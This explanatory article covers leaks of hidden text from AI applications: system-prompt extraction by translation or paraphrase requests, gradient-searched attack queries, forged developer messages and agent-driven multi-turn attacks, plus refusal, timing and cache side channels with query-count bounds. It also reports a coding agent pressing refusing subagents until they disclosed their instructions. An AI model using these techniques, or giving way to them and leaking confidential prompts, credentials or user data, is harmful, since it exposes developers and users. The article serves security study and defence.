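# Extracting hidden information from AI systems through many queries, compared with single-interaction prompt dumps

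## What is hidden in an AI application, and the two ways it gets out

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most people use them through an application, such as a shop's help desk, an email assistant or a program that answers questions about a company's files. To fit the model to the job, the developer gives it text that the user does not see, some of which is confidential. This text usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the application places before the user's message. Customer records, passages from internal documents or database search results may follow.

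Hidden text can leak from an application in two ways. In a direct dump, a reply contains the protected text, whether plain, translated or encoded. In the other, an attacker infers the text from a side channel, which is any other observable feature that depends on the text, such as a refusal, a choice of word, a probability or a delay. Inference tends to need many queries (a query is one message to the system together with the reply), while a dump may need only one. However, some dumps take many queries and some inferences take few, which matters to anyone who hopes to limit the damage by limiting queries.

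### How a request is assembled

Before the model runs, software has to turn the developer's instructions, the user's message and any other input into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the tool that does this a "chat template". OpenAI has published the format for gpt-oss, its family of open models, with an example of the whole procedure.

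Every message in that format has a role. The developer message holds what most people call the system prompt and describes the tools the model may use; OpenAI reserves the system role for housekeeping such as the current date. In the example, the developer message tells the model to answer in riddles and offers it a weather tool. A user asks about Tokyo. The model writes a line of reasoning that mentions the weather tool by name, then a call to the tool. The application runs the call and appends the result, a temperature of 20 and sun. The riddle instruction, question, reasoning, call and weather report are now in a single sequence, in which special tokens mark where each message begins and which role it has. The model's reply continues that sequence. When the user writes again, the application resends the conversation with the new message at the end, usually without the old reasoning.

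An application that answers from a document store searches it for passages related to the question and inserts the best matches into the same input sequence. Assistants with a memory do this with notes from earlier conversations. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general process, in which a system selects something from a sensitive source, assembles it into the model's input, runs the model, and lets the user observe some part of what comes out. A passage can influence an answer without appearing in it. The paper distinguishes internal exposure, where a passage reaches the model, from external leakage, where an attacker can recover the passage from what they can observe.

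The model's own reasoning is also hidden text. OpenAI advises developers not to show it to users because the company has not trained it to the same safety standard as the final answer. The reasoning can also reveal part of the setup. In the weather example, it contains the name of a tool that the user never mentioned.

At every query, the model's input contains the entire hidden text, including the parts unrelated to the question. The model can therefore copy the text out. Almost any feature of the reply may also carry a trace of the hidden text, because the model computes each token from everything before it. Another user's request is normally not in the input, so no wording will make the model repeat it unless the application keeps both users' text in one memory or document store.

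### Why the ranking of instructions is not a barrier

Developers often add a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep the prompt secret. Whether this works depends on what the model does when a user asks it to reveal the prompt. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) argued that models at the time gave a developer's text and a stranger's text much the same weight. It proposed that models should rank the application developer's instructions first, then the user's, then any that arrive from a tool or a web page.

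*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the rule precisely, with a separate level for the model provider above the developer. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of source i. The rule considers the sources in order of rank. If some replies in Bᵢ₋₁ are also in Cᵢ, it keeps only those, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. If none are, it ignores source i, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. For example, if the developer forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user demands it, no reply can satisfy both, so the model ignores the user's demand. If the user asks for the answer in Spanish, the model complies because the request doesn't conflict with any other instruction.

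No part of a running model computes these sets. The rule describes how the model ought to behave, and training makes it behave that way most of the time. Wallace and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on generated examples. When a user explicitly asked for the system prompt, the target answer was a refusal or the reply a model would give if it could not see the prompt. When a user asked something harmless, such as whether the assistant had a web browser, the target was an honest answer, so that the model would not learn to refuse every question about itself. They reported that the training improved defence against prompt extraction by 63% and also helped against attempts to obtain passwords, even though they had deliberately left such attempts out of the training data. They also wrote that powerful attacks would probably still succeed.

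That was 2024, and the training has improved since. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacking model that kept revising its attempts. The share of conflicts in which the trained model obeyed the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average over 16 tests. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. That still leaves about one failure in eight, which is too many for a security engineer to consider such an instruction a barrier. These tests cover many kinds of conflict besides prompt extraction, so they don't measure how often a prompt leaks.

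Research on the inside of models suggests a reason. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models infer the role of a text largely from its style, which outweighs the tokens that mark its role when the two disagree. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that to a model there are no instructions and no data, only a next token to predict. An operating system can deny an ordinary program access to protected memory however the program phrases its request, but nothing inside a language model enforces that kind of limit.

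The broadest recent test is by Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. They put a random 16-character code into the system prompts of 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, and instructed the models not to reveal it to anyone. An AI agent directed by a researcher then tried to persuade each model to print the code. It succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50. The other 17 could not be tested, so the success rate was about 86% among testable models. A model counted as leaking if it revealed the code once, however many earlier attempts had failed. The catalogue includes many small role-play models that are unlikely to be trusted with secrets, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also leaked the code. Models might guard sensitive information, such as a credit card number, more carefully than a meaningless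 code, but the experiment did not test this.

### What is worth protecting

How much a leak matters depends on what leaks. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues illustrate this with their own 16-character code, which would be worthless if it meant nothing, would let a thief run up bills if it were the key to a paid service, and would expose a company's customers if it opened the company's database. Credentials are the clearest case and the easiest to settle, because they don't belong in a prompt. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, says to keep them out and advises against treating the system prompt as a secret or relying on it for security.

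The case for protecting business instructions is more debatable. Wallace and colleagues note that a prompt may contain carefully developed logic that the company considers its property, and that knowing the prompt helps with other attacks. For example, someone who has read a refund assistant's rules knows what to claim to get a refund. Personal documents deserve more protection than either, and the developer can't simply remove them, because an assistant needs access to a person's email to answer questions about it. The same goes for other users' requests, which may contain anything people type into a chatbot.

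But many prompts need no protection, and some companies publish theirs. Anthropic has done so for its Claude apps since August 2024, and xAI publishes the prompts of its chatbot Grok in a public code repository, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The institute found no published prompts from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Igor Babuschkin of xAI, quoted by Willison, wrote that the company deliberately leaves its prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks Grok to do.

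Published system prompts are not always complete. Anthropic's *System prompts* page covers one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, and omits the versions for other chats. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, welcomes Anthropic's publication of prompts but regrets that it does not extend to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two other Anthropic products. He also notes that xAI attributed Grok's antisemitic replies to a line in its system prompt, but that the line does not appear in the prompt history xAI had published. An outsider who wants to know a model's actual instructions may therefore still have a reason to extract them, and can check the result against the published portion.

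### Direct or inferred, one query or many

The route by which a secret escapes and the number of queries that it takes are separate matters. All four combinations occur.

| | One query | Many queries |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct dump** | One reply reproduces the system prompt. | The prompt comes out in portions over several turns, or a document store comes out passage by passage. |
| **Side channel** | One reply arrives with a full list of token probabilities. | A long run of refusals or delays answers one guess after another. |

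A prompt may be too long for one reply, or the model may refuse to print all of it at once but still output it a paragraph at a time. The dump is still direct because every portion is verbatim, even though it takes ten or more queries. Extracting a document store also takes many queries, because each one retrieves only the few passages that match it. Huang and colleagues define the attacker's aim as maximizing |V₁ ∪ … ∪ Vₙ|, where Vⱼ is the set of passages recovered from query j and n is the query budget, the number of queries available. Recovering the same passage twice adds nothing, so the attacker has to vary the questions.

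Token probabilities, the model's numerical likelihoods for each possible next token, are the opposite exception. Some services return them with the reply. The vocabulary of gpt-oss has about 200,000 tokens, so a full list for one position would hold about 200,000 numbers, all influenced by the hidden prompt. Researchers have reconstructed prompts from lists of this kind, though the lists don't contain the prompt itself. A refusal reveals far less. If it depends on the secret at all, it may reveal only the answer to a single yes/no question. A system that answers an attacker's guesses in this way is called an oracle.

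Most tests of prompt security look only for direct dumps. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues counted a leak when the exact code appeared in a reply, which is an objective test but misses partial or encoded leaks. One of the tests that Guo and colleagues used hides the answer to a mathematics problem in a tutoring assistant's prompt and counts a reply that only hints at the answer as safe. That rule suits a tutor but not a secret that someone can piece together from hints, so a high score on such tests is weak evidence that a secret is safe from inference. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues did anticipate this problem, and their system prompt also forbade the model to confirm or deny guesses. They still report a behaviour in one model, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.6-Pro, that might have served as an oracle.

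### Who the attacker is

The attacker in nearly all of these studies is a user of the application, who can send any message, read the replies, change tactics after a refusal, and start again the next day, but cannot see the model's internal workings. Huang and colleagues distinguish a user who knows only what the application is for from one who has also worked out something about how it is built, such as whether its document search matches wording or meaning. A user can try for a direct dump and also watch side channels.

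Another customer on the same servers can observe less. Providers run many customers' requests on shared machines, and many use prompt caching. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the machine reuses the earlier computation and the reply starts sooner. If the provider shares the cache between customers, an attacker can send the provider a guess at how someone else's request begins and time the reply, without ever contacting the victim's application. A reply that starts quickly suggests that the guess was right.

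An observer of encrypted traffic, such as an internet provider or a stranger on the same wireless network, does not need to send anything to learn about a conversation. Encryption hides the words but generally leaves the size and timing of the data packets visible, and chatbots tend to send replies in small pieces as the model produces them. Researchers have inferred the subject of conversations from those patterns. The number of observations depends on how much the victim chats, so limiting queries per customer does not help. Ranking instructions by priority does not help either, because neither this observer nor the customer who times replies asks the model to disobey instructions.

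### Blind SQL injection, the older example

Attackers were extracting secrets through yes/no answers before language models existed. Programs query most databases in a language called SQL. In SQL injection, which David C dates back nearly 30 years, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a field on a web page and the database runs it as a command. If the page displays the result, the attacker gets a direct dump of the data.

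Often the page displays nothing useful, so the attacker has to work blind. The page may still change depending on whether a condition in the injected fragment was true. For example, a product listing may appear or not. The attacker can therefore ask whether the first character of a password is in the first half of the possible characters, and keep halving the remaining possibilities with further questions. If the password uses only the 62 letters and digits, six questions identify one character and 96 identify a password of 16. If the page looks the same either way, the attacker can tell the database to pause for a few seconds when the condition is true, and infer the answer from the delay.

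The attack takes relatively few queries because the attacker can test one character at a time. If the system only confirmed or denied complete guesses, the attacker could need as many as 62¹⁶ attempts, roughly 5 followed by 28 zeros. Similarly, the number of queries needed to extract a secret from an AI application through its refusals depends on whether the attacker can test part of the secret or only the whole.

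Unlike a database, which gives the same answer to the same question every time, a model usually picks its words with some randomness, so an attacker may have to repeat a question and take the most common answer. David C thinks it is dangerous to liken attacks on language models to SQL injection, because SQL injection has a reliable fix. Parameterised queries make the database treat whatever the user typed as a value and never as a command, and he doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent. Even a perfect equivalent would leave some side channels open, because the answers of a model that always obeyed its developer would still depend on the hidden instructions.

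## Getting the system prompt in one reply

In February 2023, people outside Microsoft got its search chatbot, Bing Chat, to print its system prompt. Ars Technica reported the attack, and The Verge published the chatbot's "secret rules" and explained why it called itself Sydney. People later claimed to have extracted prompts from other products, including GitHub's programming assistant Copilot Chat. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) pointed out that the people who post such texts rarely have the real prompt to compare them with. Language models can easily write plausible prompts, so a convincing dump may be made up.

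### The first measurements

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the prompts themselves. They gave 853 prompts from three collections to 11 models, including GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, and tried to extract them. They wrote five queries requesting the sentences of the conversation so far in slightly different ways, then used GPT-4 to paraphrase these into 100 more. Sending all 105 to GPT-4 cost less than a dollar per prompt. Each query started a new conversation, so a refusal didn't affect the next attempt.

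An extraction counted as exact if it contained every sentence of the prompt word for word, and as approximate if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order, with gaps allowed. The attack approximately recovered 68% of prompts from Alpaca, a small model, 86% from GPT-4, and 95% from the largest Llama 2. Exact recovery ranged from 43% to 74% across models. In preliminary tests, the five handwritten queries alone had been enough for most prompts. Llama 2 and the GPT models mark where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, but the attack still extracted most of their prompts.

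Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, replaced the handwritten wording with an automatic search. The attacker sets up a stand-in model and a collection D of practice system prompts, then looks for a query q that makes the stand-in repeat them. The search minimises

L(q) = −Σ (1/|p|) · log Pr(p | p ⊕ q), summed over every prompt p in D.

Here p ⊕ q is the prompt followed by the query, Pr is the probability that the model replies with the exact text of p, and |p| is the number of tokens in p. Dividing by |p| stops long prompts from dominating the sum.

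Repeating a prompt exactly is hard. A model that copied each token correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, would reproduce a 200-token prompt without error only 13% of the time. The search therefore starts by looking for queries that elicit the first few tokens of each practice prompt, then lengthens the target step by step. At each step, it uses the model's gradients to estimate how changing the query's tokens would change L(q), and picks promising replacements. It stops when L(q) no longer falls.

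The attacker then sends several finished queries to the real application and keeps what the replies have in common. Hui and colleagues used this method on 50 applications on Poe, a site that hosts chatbots, and recovered the exact prompts of 68% of them, compared with 20% for handwritten queries. The trial and error takes place on the attacker's own machine, where the victim cannot see it, so a limit on queries applies only to the last and shortest part of the attack.

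Queries tuned in this way do less well on some later models. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the method of Hui and colleagues three attempts at extracting a known prompt of 1,168 tokens. They scored how closely the result matched the prompt in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match. The method scored 0.77 on DeepSeek V3 and 0.45 on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Raccoon, a catalogue of handwritten templates, scored higher on both models, with 0.95 and 0.70 respectively.

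### Why a model translates its own instructions

Many of the requests that work today ask the model to do a routine task on its instructions, such as translating them, simplifying them, numbering the lines or checking them for compliance, without asking for a secret. If the instructions contain a secret, the output includes it. The system prompt that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues gave to their 363 models specifically prohibited revealing the secret code through translation, but 116 of the models still revealed it when asked to translate the instructions into French.

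Zheng and colleagues borrow an explanation from earlier research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. Some requests succeed because they look unlike anything the model has learned to refuse. A developer can train a model to refuse explicit demands for its system prompt, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the same model has also learned from many translations that keep every name, number and code unchanged. A request to translate the system prompt resembles both kinds of training example, and the model may treat it as an ordinary translation. Other requests create a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be discreet. For example, someone can claim to be an auditor and give a case number, which makes disclosure seem helpful.

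Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, looked for the cause inside the model. When a language model chooses each token, it weights the earlier tokens by how relevant they appear, which is called attention. They compared A₁, the average attention on the developer's instruction not to disclose the prompt, with A₂, the average attention on the attacker's message. The ratio A₁ / (A₁ + A₂) is low when the attacker's message gets much more attention than the instruction. For each of three open models, they combined 10 system prompts, 100 protective instructions and 200 attack queries into 200,000 cases.

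When the prompt leaked, the ratio tended to be lower, and the difference was already there at the first token of the reply. Yang and colleagues traced this difference through the calculation. The two texts start out about even, but the attacker's message then scores slightly higher for relevance, probably because the model is composing a reply to it. The last step, softmax, exponentiates the scores before turning them into shares, which makes a small lead large.

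Hui and colleagues noticed while designing their search that a reply that opens with the first words of the system prompt is likely to continue with the rest. This fits the importance of the first token, and it means an attacker mainly has to get the model to start copying.

This account may reverse cause and effect. A model about to refuse would presumably attend to the instruction to refuse, in which case low attention would be a result of the leak. The three models are also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and far weaker than those behind today's main chatbots.

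### Leaks in deployed applications

The same researchers also attacked applications that people actually use. They chose 200 from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe, and the agent-building services of ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They collected attack queries that circulate openly among security enthusiasts and sent each one ten times to every application. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 leaked their system prompts, or 89%. The worst platform leaked in 93.5% of cases and the best in 81%. (These applications are separate from LeakBench, a set of 50 system prompts that Yang and colleagues assembled for testing defences.)

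About 52% of the leaking applications had a line in their prompt forbidding disclosure. We can't judge how much such a line helps without also knowing how common it is among the 136 applications that didn't leak. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect directly on four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Adding the line reduced the extractions' average score for closeness to the true prompt from 0.72 to 0.68, though the score rose slightly on Claude Opus 4.5.

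Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, which is enough to copy it. Far fewer contained anything a thief could use directly: about 5% included text from private documents, 3% the developer's personal details, such as a phone number or home address, and 1.6% (about 17 applications) credentials. One popular travel planner's prompt included the key to a paid mapping service. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI's published policy is that such problems don't suit a bug bounty, because there is no single bug to fix.

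Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) found much the same in a larger study of one platform, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions and files. The researchers drew a random 5% from a list of 349,000 and sent a fixed set of attack prompts to the 14,904 that still existed. About 92% leaked their system prompts (the paper gives both 92.20% and 92.90%). Because the sample was random, it consists largely of little-used GPTs whose creators may never have thought about secrecy. OpenAI has also released several generations of models since, so the figure may no longer hold.

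### One code, 363 models

A survey of applications can't show whether a leak is due to a weak model or a careless developer. NEVAN, an audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, varied only the model. They tried to get the code from 296 models, using one type of request at a time and dropping each model once it leaked. The table shows which type of request got the code first.

| What the request asked for | Models | User messages in the successful conversation |
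|---|---|---|
| A French translation of the instructions | 116 | 1 |
| A simpler version in English | 67 | 1 |
| A translation, paraphrase or local adaptation in another language | 50 | 1 |
| A form filled in with details from the conversation | 21 | 2 |
| Reasoning in a part of the reply that is supposedly invisible | 18 | 1 |
| Something else, such as a new layout or an audit | 24 | 1 to 5 |

At least 268 of the 296 captures came from a conversation with a single user message. This count leaves out earlier failed attempts, so it doesn't show that one query was enough to break these models. For example, a model that leaked its code in response to a simpler English version had already resisted the French translation. Still, about a third of the testable models leaked their codes in response to the first type of request, and most of the rest did so in response to requests that anyone could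 think of. The attacking agent found another 59 codes working alone for about five and a half hours.

The researcher then steered the agent through about 2,700 more conversations with the 51 remaining models, an average of 53 per model, but got only one more code. They tried dozens of languages, including invented ones such as Tolkien's Quenya, and asked for the instructions as database commands, configuration files and log entries. They also forged messages from the developer.

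The 50 models that didn't leak the code include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. For three of these companies, the results suggest a fairly recent improvement. Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash leaked the code, but the later versions Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash didn't. OpenAI's results are less consistent, since GPT-5 didn't leak the code, GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 did, and GPT-5.5 didn't. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that prompts were, if anything, slightly easier to extract from more capable models, but that no longer seems to be true of these four companies' newest flagship models.

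However, capability alone doesn't explain the difference. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, recent models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai, both leaked the code. Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.6-Pro never printed it, but a variant labelled "ultraspeed" did. Developers can't assume that a test result for one model holds for a close variant.

The 50 are not necessarily secure. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues say that their results show only that their own attempts failed. A model that leaked in one conversation out of 20 would still have about a 7% chance of not leaking in 53 independent attempts. These attempts were not independent, since one agent and one researcher devised them all, and a different attacker might have succeeded.

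The researchers didn't repeat their trials, so the figure of 296 doesn't measure how reliably each model leaks. They tried French first and credited each capture to the first technique that worked, so the 116 French captures aren't evidence that French works better than Korean or Turkish. They tested only one secret, the meaningless code, and a model might treat a company's ordinary instructions as less sensitive than something labelled a secret code.

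### Checking that a dump is genuine

The software in that audit had the code and flagged any reply that contained it. A real attacker sees only the reply and has to decide whether to believe it. The usual method is to extract the prompt several times and compare the results, assuming that true copies will match and invented ones will vary.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate how much of the true prompt an extraction contains, using 16,000 extractions for which they knew the true prompt. The model's input is the extraction together with the others from the same target. The attacker keeps the extraction with the highest estimate and accepts it as correct if the estimate is at least 90%. For most of the target models they tested, more than nine in ten accepted extractions were correct.

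They then used a simpler version of the comparison on commercial chatbots. Bing Chat had instructions not to discuss its prompt. A request in English failed, probably because a filter blocked replies that contained the original text, but a request in Japanese produced the prompt in Japanese. An attacker can translate such dumps from several languages back into English and compare them to gain some confidence in the wording.

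For Claude 3 Sonnet, Zhang and colleagues could also compare the extractions with a prompt that an Anthropic employee had made public. The extractions agreed with one another in every language, but they lacked three sentences of the public version and had one extra. Zhang and colleagues thought Anthropic had probably updated the prompt between the two dates, which is plausible because the public version dated from 4 March 2024 and the extraction from 13 March. But the model may instead have left out the same three sentences every time. Comparing the extractions with one another can't settle this, because it reveals only mistakes that differ between extractions.

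The same limit applies to the survey of 1,200 applications. Yang and colleagues asked the developers they could reach to confirm the leaks. Otherwise, they accepted a leak if at least 7 of 10 replies to the same query agreed in content and two researchers independently judged it genuine. Ten replies to one query are a good check for random inventions, but a weaker one for a plausible prompt that the model makes up the same way every time. To detect that, the attacker needs extractions obtained in different ways.

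Zheng and colleagues had an AI coding agent attack 41 models, choosing among 14 kinds of single message and 14 kinds of longer conversation. The agent scored each approach s as r + √2 · √(ln N / n), where r is the share of attempts with s that had succeeded, n is the number of those attempts, and N is the number of attempts of every kind. The first term favours approaches that have worked, and the second favours those the agent has rarely tried. The agent had up to 20 attempts per model. It reportedly succeeded with all 41, in an average of 2.8 turns. The average was 4.8 turns for models that companies offer only as a service and 1.3 for hobbyists' adaptations of open models.

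The researchers counted an extraction as successful if repeated runs of one approach and runs of different approaches produced text with similar meaning, with an average similarity score of at least 0.7. With a threshold of 0.85, fewer than half of the 41 models would have counted. Only one extraction, from Grok, was verbatim. About 68% of the extractions contained little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and harmless. A model trained on those principles would probably recite them whatever its system prompt contained, or even without one. The 41 successes out of 41 are therefore much weaker evidence of leaking than the 296 exact codes.

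Zheng and colleagues' results are more convincing where they could check the extracted prompt. Their extraction from Grok scored 0.89 against the prompt that xAI had published. The agent scored 0.87 on Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 on OpenAI's Codex CLI, two programming assistants whose prompts anyone can read in the source code. Anthropic's Claude Code, also a programming assistant, disclosed its own instructions when a user asked it to compare them with those of its subagents, the helper programs to which it delegates work. The subagents refused at first but disclosed theirs after further prompting from Claude Code. One of the resulting texts scored 0.94 against a copy that other people had recovered by taking apart the software. That prompt was never well hidden, because the software runs on the user's own computer.

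More attempts at extracting Claude Sonnet 4's instructions helped only when the agent chose among the 28 approaches. Its best score then rose from 0.76 with three attempts to 0.87 with five and 0.89 with ten. When it simply asked for the instructions, its best score was 0.80 whether it had three, five or ten attempts. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes an experiment in which attacks over several turns of a conversation raised the average success rate from 17.7% to 86.2%. It links the vulnerability to sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with the user.

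A single reply may contain the entire system prompt, but an attacker needs at least one more reply to compare it with to check whether it is real. The test that Zheng and colleagues used takes at least three extractions, two by the same approach and one by another, so the 2.8 turns probably understate how many a verified result needs. Yang and colleagues sent each query ten times, and Zhang and colleagues sent up to 105 queries per prompt. These numbers are still small, and an attacker who spreads the queries over a few days may look like an ordinary customer.

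Credentials are an exception. An attacker who finds what looks like the key to a mapping service can test it on that service right away, without querying the AI application again.

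## How many queries a secret costs

An attacker who wants a direct dump tries different requests until one gets the model to output the secret. If the attacker instead infers the secret from a side channel, each reply removes only part of their uncertainty. The number of queries they need then depends on their initial uncertainty and how much an average reply reduces it, both of which information theory measures in bits.

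### Measuring a secret in bits

The entropy of a secret is the attacker's uncertainty about it. If the secret S has the value s with probability p(s), its entropy is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) · log₂ p(s), summed over every possible value.

When K values are equally likely, this is log₂ K, the number of times the attacker must halve the list of candidates to get down to one. A yes/no fact that is equally likely to be true or false has 1 bit of entropy. A random four-digit PIN has about 13.3 bits, and a random code of 16 letters and digits has 16 · log₂ 62, or about 95. The blind SQL injection described earlier needed 96 questions for a password of that kind, so it is about as efficient as yes/no questions can be.

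Entropy depends on what the attacker already knows. A yes/no fact that the attacker is 90% sure of has only 0.47 bits of entropy left. A system prompt is mostly ordinary English, which is far easier to predict than a random code of the same length. Often the attacker wants only part of the text. If a refund assistant has a spending limit that must be one of 16 round sums, finding the limit takes 4 bits, however long the rest of the prompt is.

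Mutual information measures how much a reply helps. If Z is whatever the attacker observes, such as the text of the reply or the fact that the model refused, then

I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z),

where H(S | Z) is the average uncertainty left after seeing Z. For a single query, this is the number of bits per query. Suppose an assistant refuses a certain request 55% of the time if some hidden fact is true and 50% of the time if it is false. An attacker who starts with no idea and sees a refusal now thinks the fact 52.4% likely to be true. The reply has provided about 0.0018 bits. If the assistant always refused when the fact was true and never when it was false, the reply would provide the full 1 bit.

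A model either refuses or doesn't, so observing which it does reveals at most 1 bit. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token of text could carry up to 17.6 bits, and a 200-token reply could carry about 3,500 bits, many times more than the 16-character code requires. Most long replies reveal far less than that, because mutual information includes only what depends on the secret.

### The smallest possible number of queries

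Suppose the secret is uniformly random, with H bits of entropy, and no query reveals more than I bits on average, whatever the attacker has already learned. After N queries, at least H − N·I bits of uncertainty remain, so recovering the secret with certainty takes at least H/I queries.

Fano's inequality, which dates from the early 1950s, limits how much uncertainty can remain if the attacker's final guess is usually right. Imagine that someone who knows the secret has to correct the guess. They first say whether it is right, which takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, which happens with probability ε or less, they also have to supply the secret, which takes at most H bits. The remaining uncertainty therefore can't exceed 1 + εH on average. Combining the two limits gives

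H − N·I ≤ 1 + εH, and so N ≥ ((1 − ε)H − 1) / I.

For the 16-character code and an allowed error of 1%, the numerator is about 93. An attacker who gets 1 bit per query therefore needs at least 94 queries, and one who gets 0.0018 bits per query needs at least 52,000. The bound of 94 is slightly below the true minimum of 96, because 94 yes/no answers can distinguish fewer than half of the possible codes.

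Cryptographers use such floors to judge how well a device protects its key. De Cherisey, Guilley and colleagues (2019), in *Best Information is Most Successful*, derived one that holds for any method of analysing the measurements, even by the best-informed attacker. *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (2021) also starts from Fano's inequality, but calculates the mutual information numerically to give chip designers a tighter guarantee. As *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) points out, Fano's inequality limits what the best possible attack can achieve, but can't be used to predict how well an actual attack will do.

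The guarantee also depends on an accurate value of I. If a developer measures 0.001 bits per query for one kind of question, other kinds may still reveal more. A complete guess at a four-digit PIN yields only about 0.0015 bits, because the answer is almost always no, as the attacker expects. If the same assistant will also say whether the PIN is above 5,000, that reply yields a full bit, and questions like this reduce the number of queries needed from thousands to 14.

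*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) gives a similar estimate of about H/b queries when each answer leaks b bits. It reports recovering an n-bit secret, such as an access key, with about n yes/no questions and a success rate above 99%. That requires almost perfect answers, because if each of 96 answers were right 99% of the time, all of them would be right only 38% of the time. The results come from a simulated company assistant, so they are weak evidence about real ones. The paper also describes an attacker who reconstructed a 500-word report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns. Twenty yes/no answers provide at most 20 bits, so the replies must have contained most of that text.

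### Reading one noisy bit

For a single yes/no fact (H = 1), the floor is negative and therefore useless, because the 1 bit that Fano's inequality allows for correcting the guess is as large as the secret. A sharper version for yes/no facts is N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I, where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. In the example with refusal rates of 50% and 55%, it gives a minimum of about 510 queries for a 1% error. The simplest way to read the bit takes about four times as many.

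The attacker sends the same query n times, each in a new conversation, and works out the share of refusals. Let p₀ be the refusal rate if the fact is false, p₁ the rate if it is true, and Δ the difference between them. The observed share varies by chance around the true rate, with a standard deviation of σ₀/√n or σ₁/√n, where σ = √(p(1 − p)). The attacker picks a threshold between the two rates and answers yes if the share is above it. To be wrong only 1% of the time, the threshold has to lie z = 2.33 standard deviations from each rate. The gap must therefore satisfy Δ = z(σ₀ + σ₁)/√n, which gives

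n = z²(σ₀ + σ₁)² / Δ².

| Refusal rate if the fact is false | If it is true | Bits per query | Queries for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.53 | 5 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.029 | 130 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.0018 | 2,150 |
| 50% | 52% | 0.0003 | 13,500 |

(The formula is unreliable for very small n, so the figure of 5 comes from the exact probabilities.)

Claims that a side channel takes thousands of queries per bit are therefore true when the two rates are a few percentage points apart and both near 50%. Halving the difference quadruples the number of queries needed. The claims are false when the secret changes the model's behaviour outright, as a prompt instruction forbidding a topic may do.

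The number of queries needed depends on the rates themselves as well as the difference between them. Suppose a certain phrase never appears if the fact is false and appears in 5% of replies if it is true. The difference is again five points, but a single appearance shows that the fact is true. If the fact is true, the chance of the phrase not appearing in 90 queries is less than 1%. An attacker would therefore benefit from looking for replies that should be impossible under one of the two hypotheses. The next section covers refusal rates that researchers have measured on real models, which include both large and small differences.

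Attackers can also use fewer queries by stopping once the evidence is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how in the 1940s. After each reply, the attacker takes the logarithm of how much more likely that reply is under one hypothesis than the other, adds it to a running total, and stops when the total passes an upper or lower limit. For rates of 50% and 55%, this takes about 900 queries on average instead of 2,150, though an unlucky run takes longer.

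Reading a whole secret this way takes more queries than multiplying the number for one answer by the secret's length suggests. To get all 96 answers right 99% of the time, the attacker needs an error rate of only about 0.01% on each. At rates of 50% and 55%, that takes about 5,500 queries per answer and 525,000 in total, ten times the minimum of 52,000. An attacker who can choose any question can use fewer queries by asking overlapping questions that expose earlier mistakes, as a check digit exposes a mistyped account number.

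The same reasoning applies to delays. Suppose a reply takes Δ longer if the fact is true, and delays vary with a standard deviation of σ in either case. The average of n delays varies by σ/√n, and a threshold halfway between the two expected values is Δ/2 from each, so

n = 4z²σ² / Δ².

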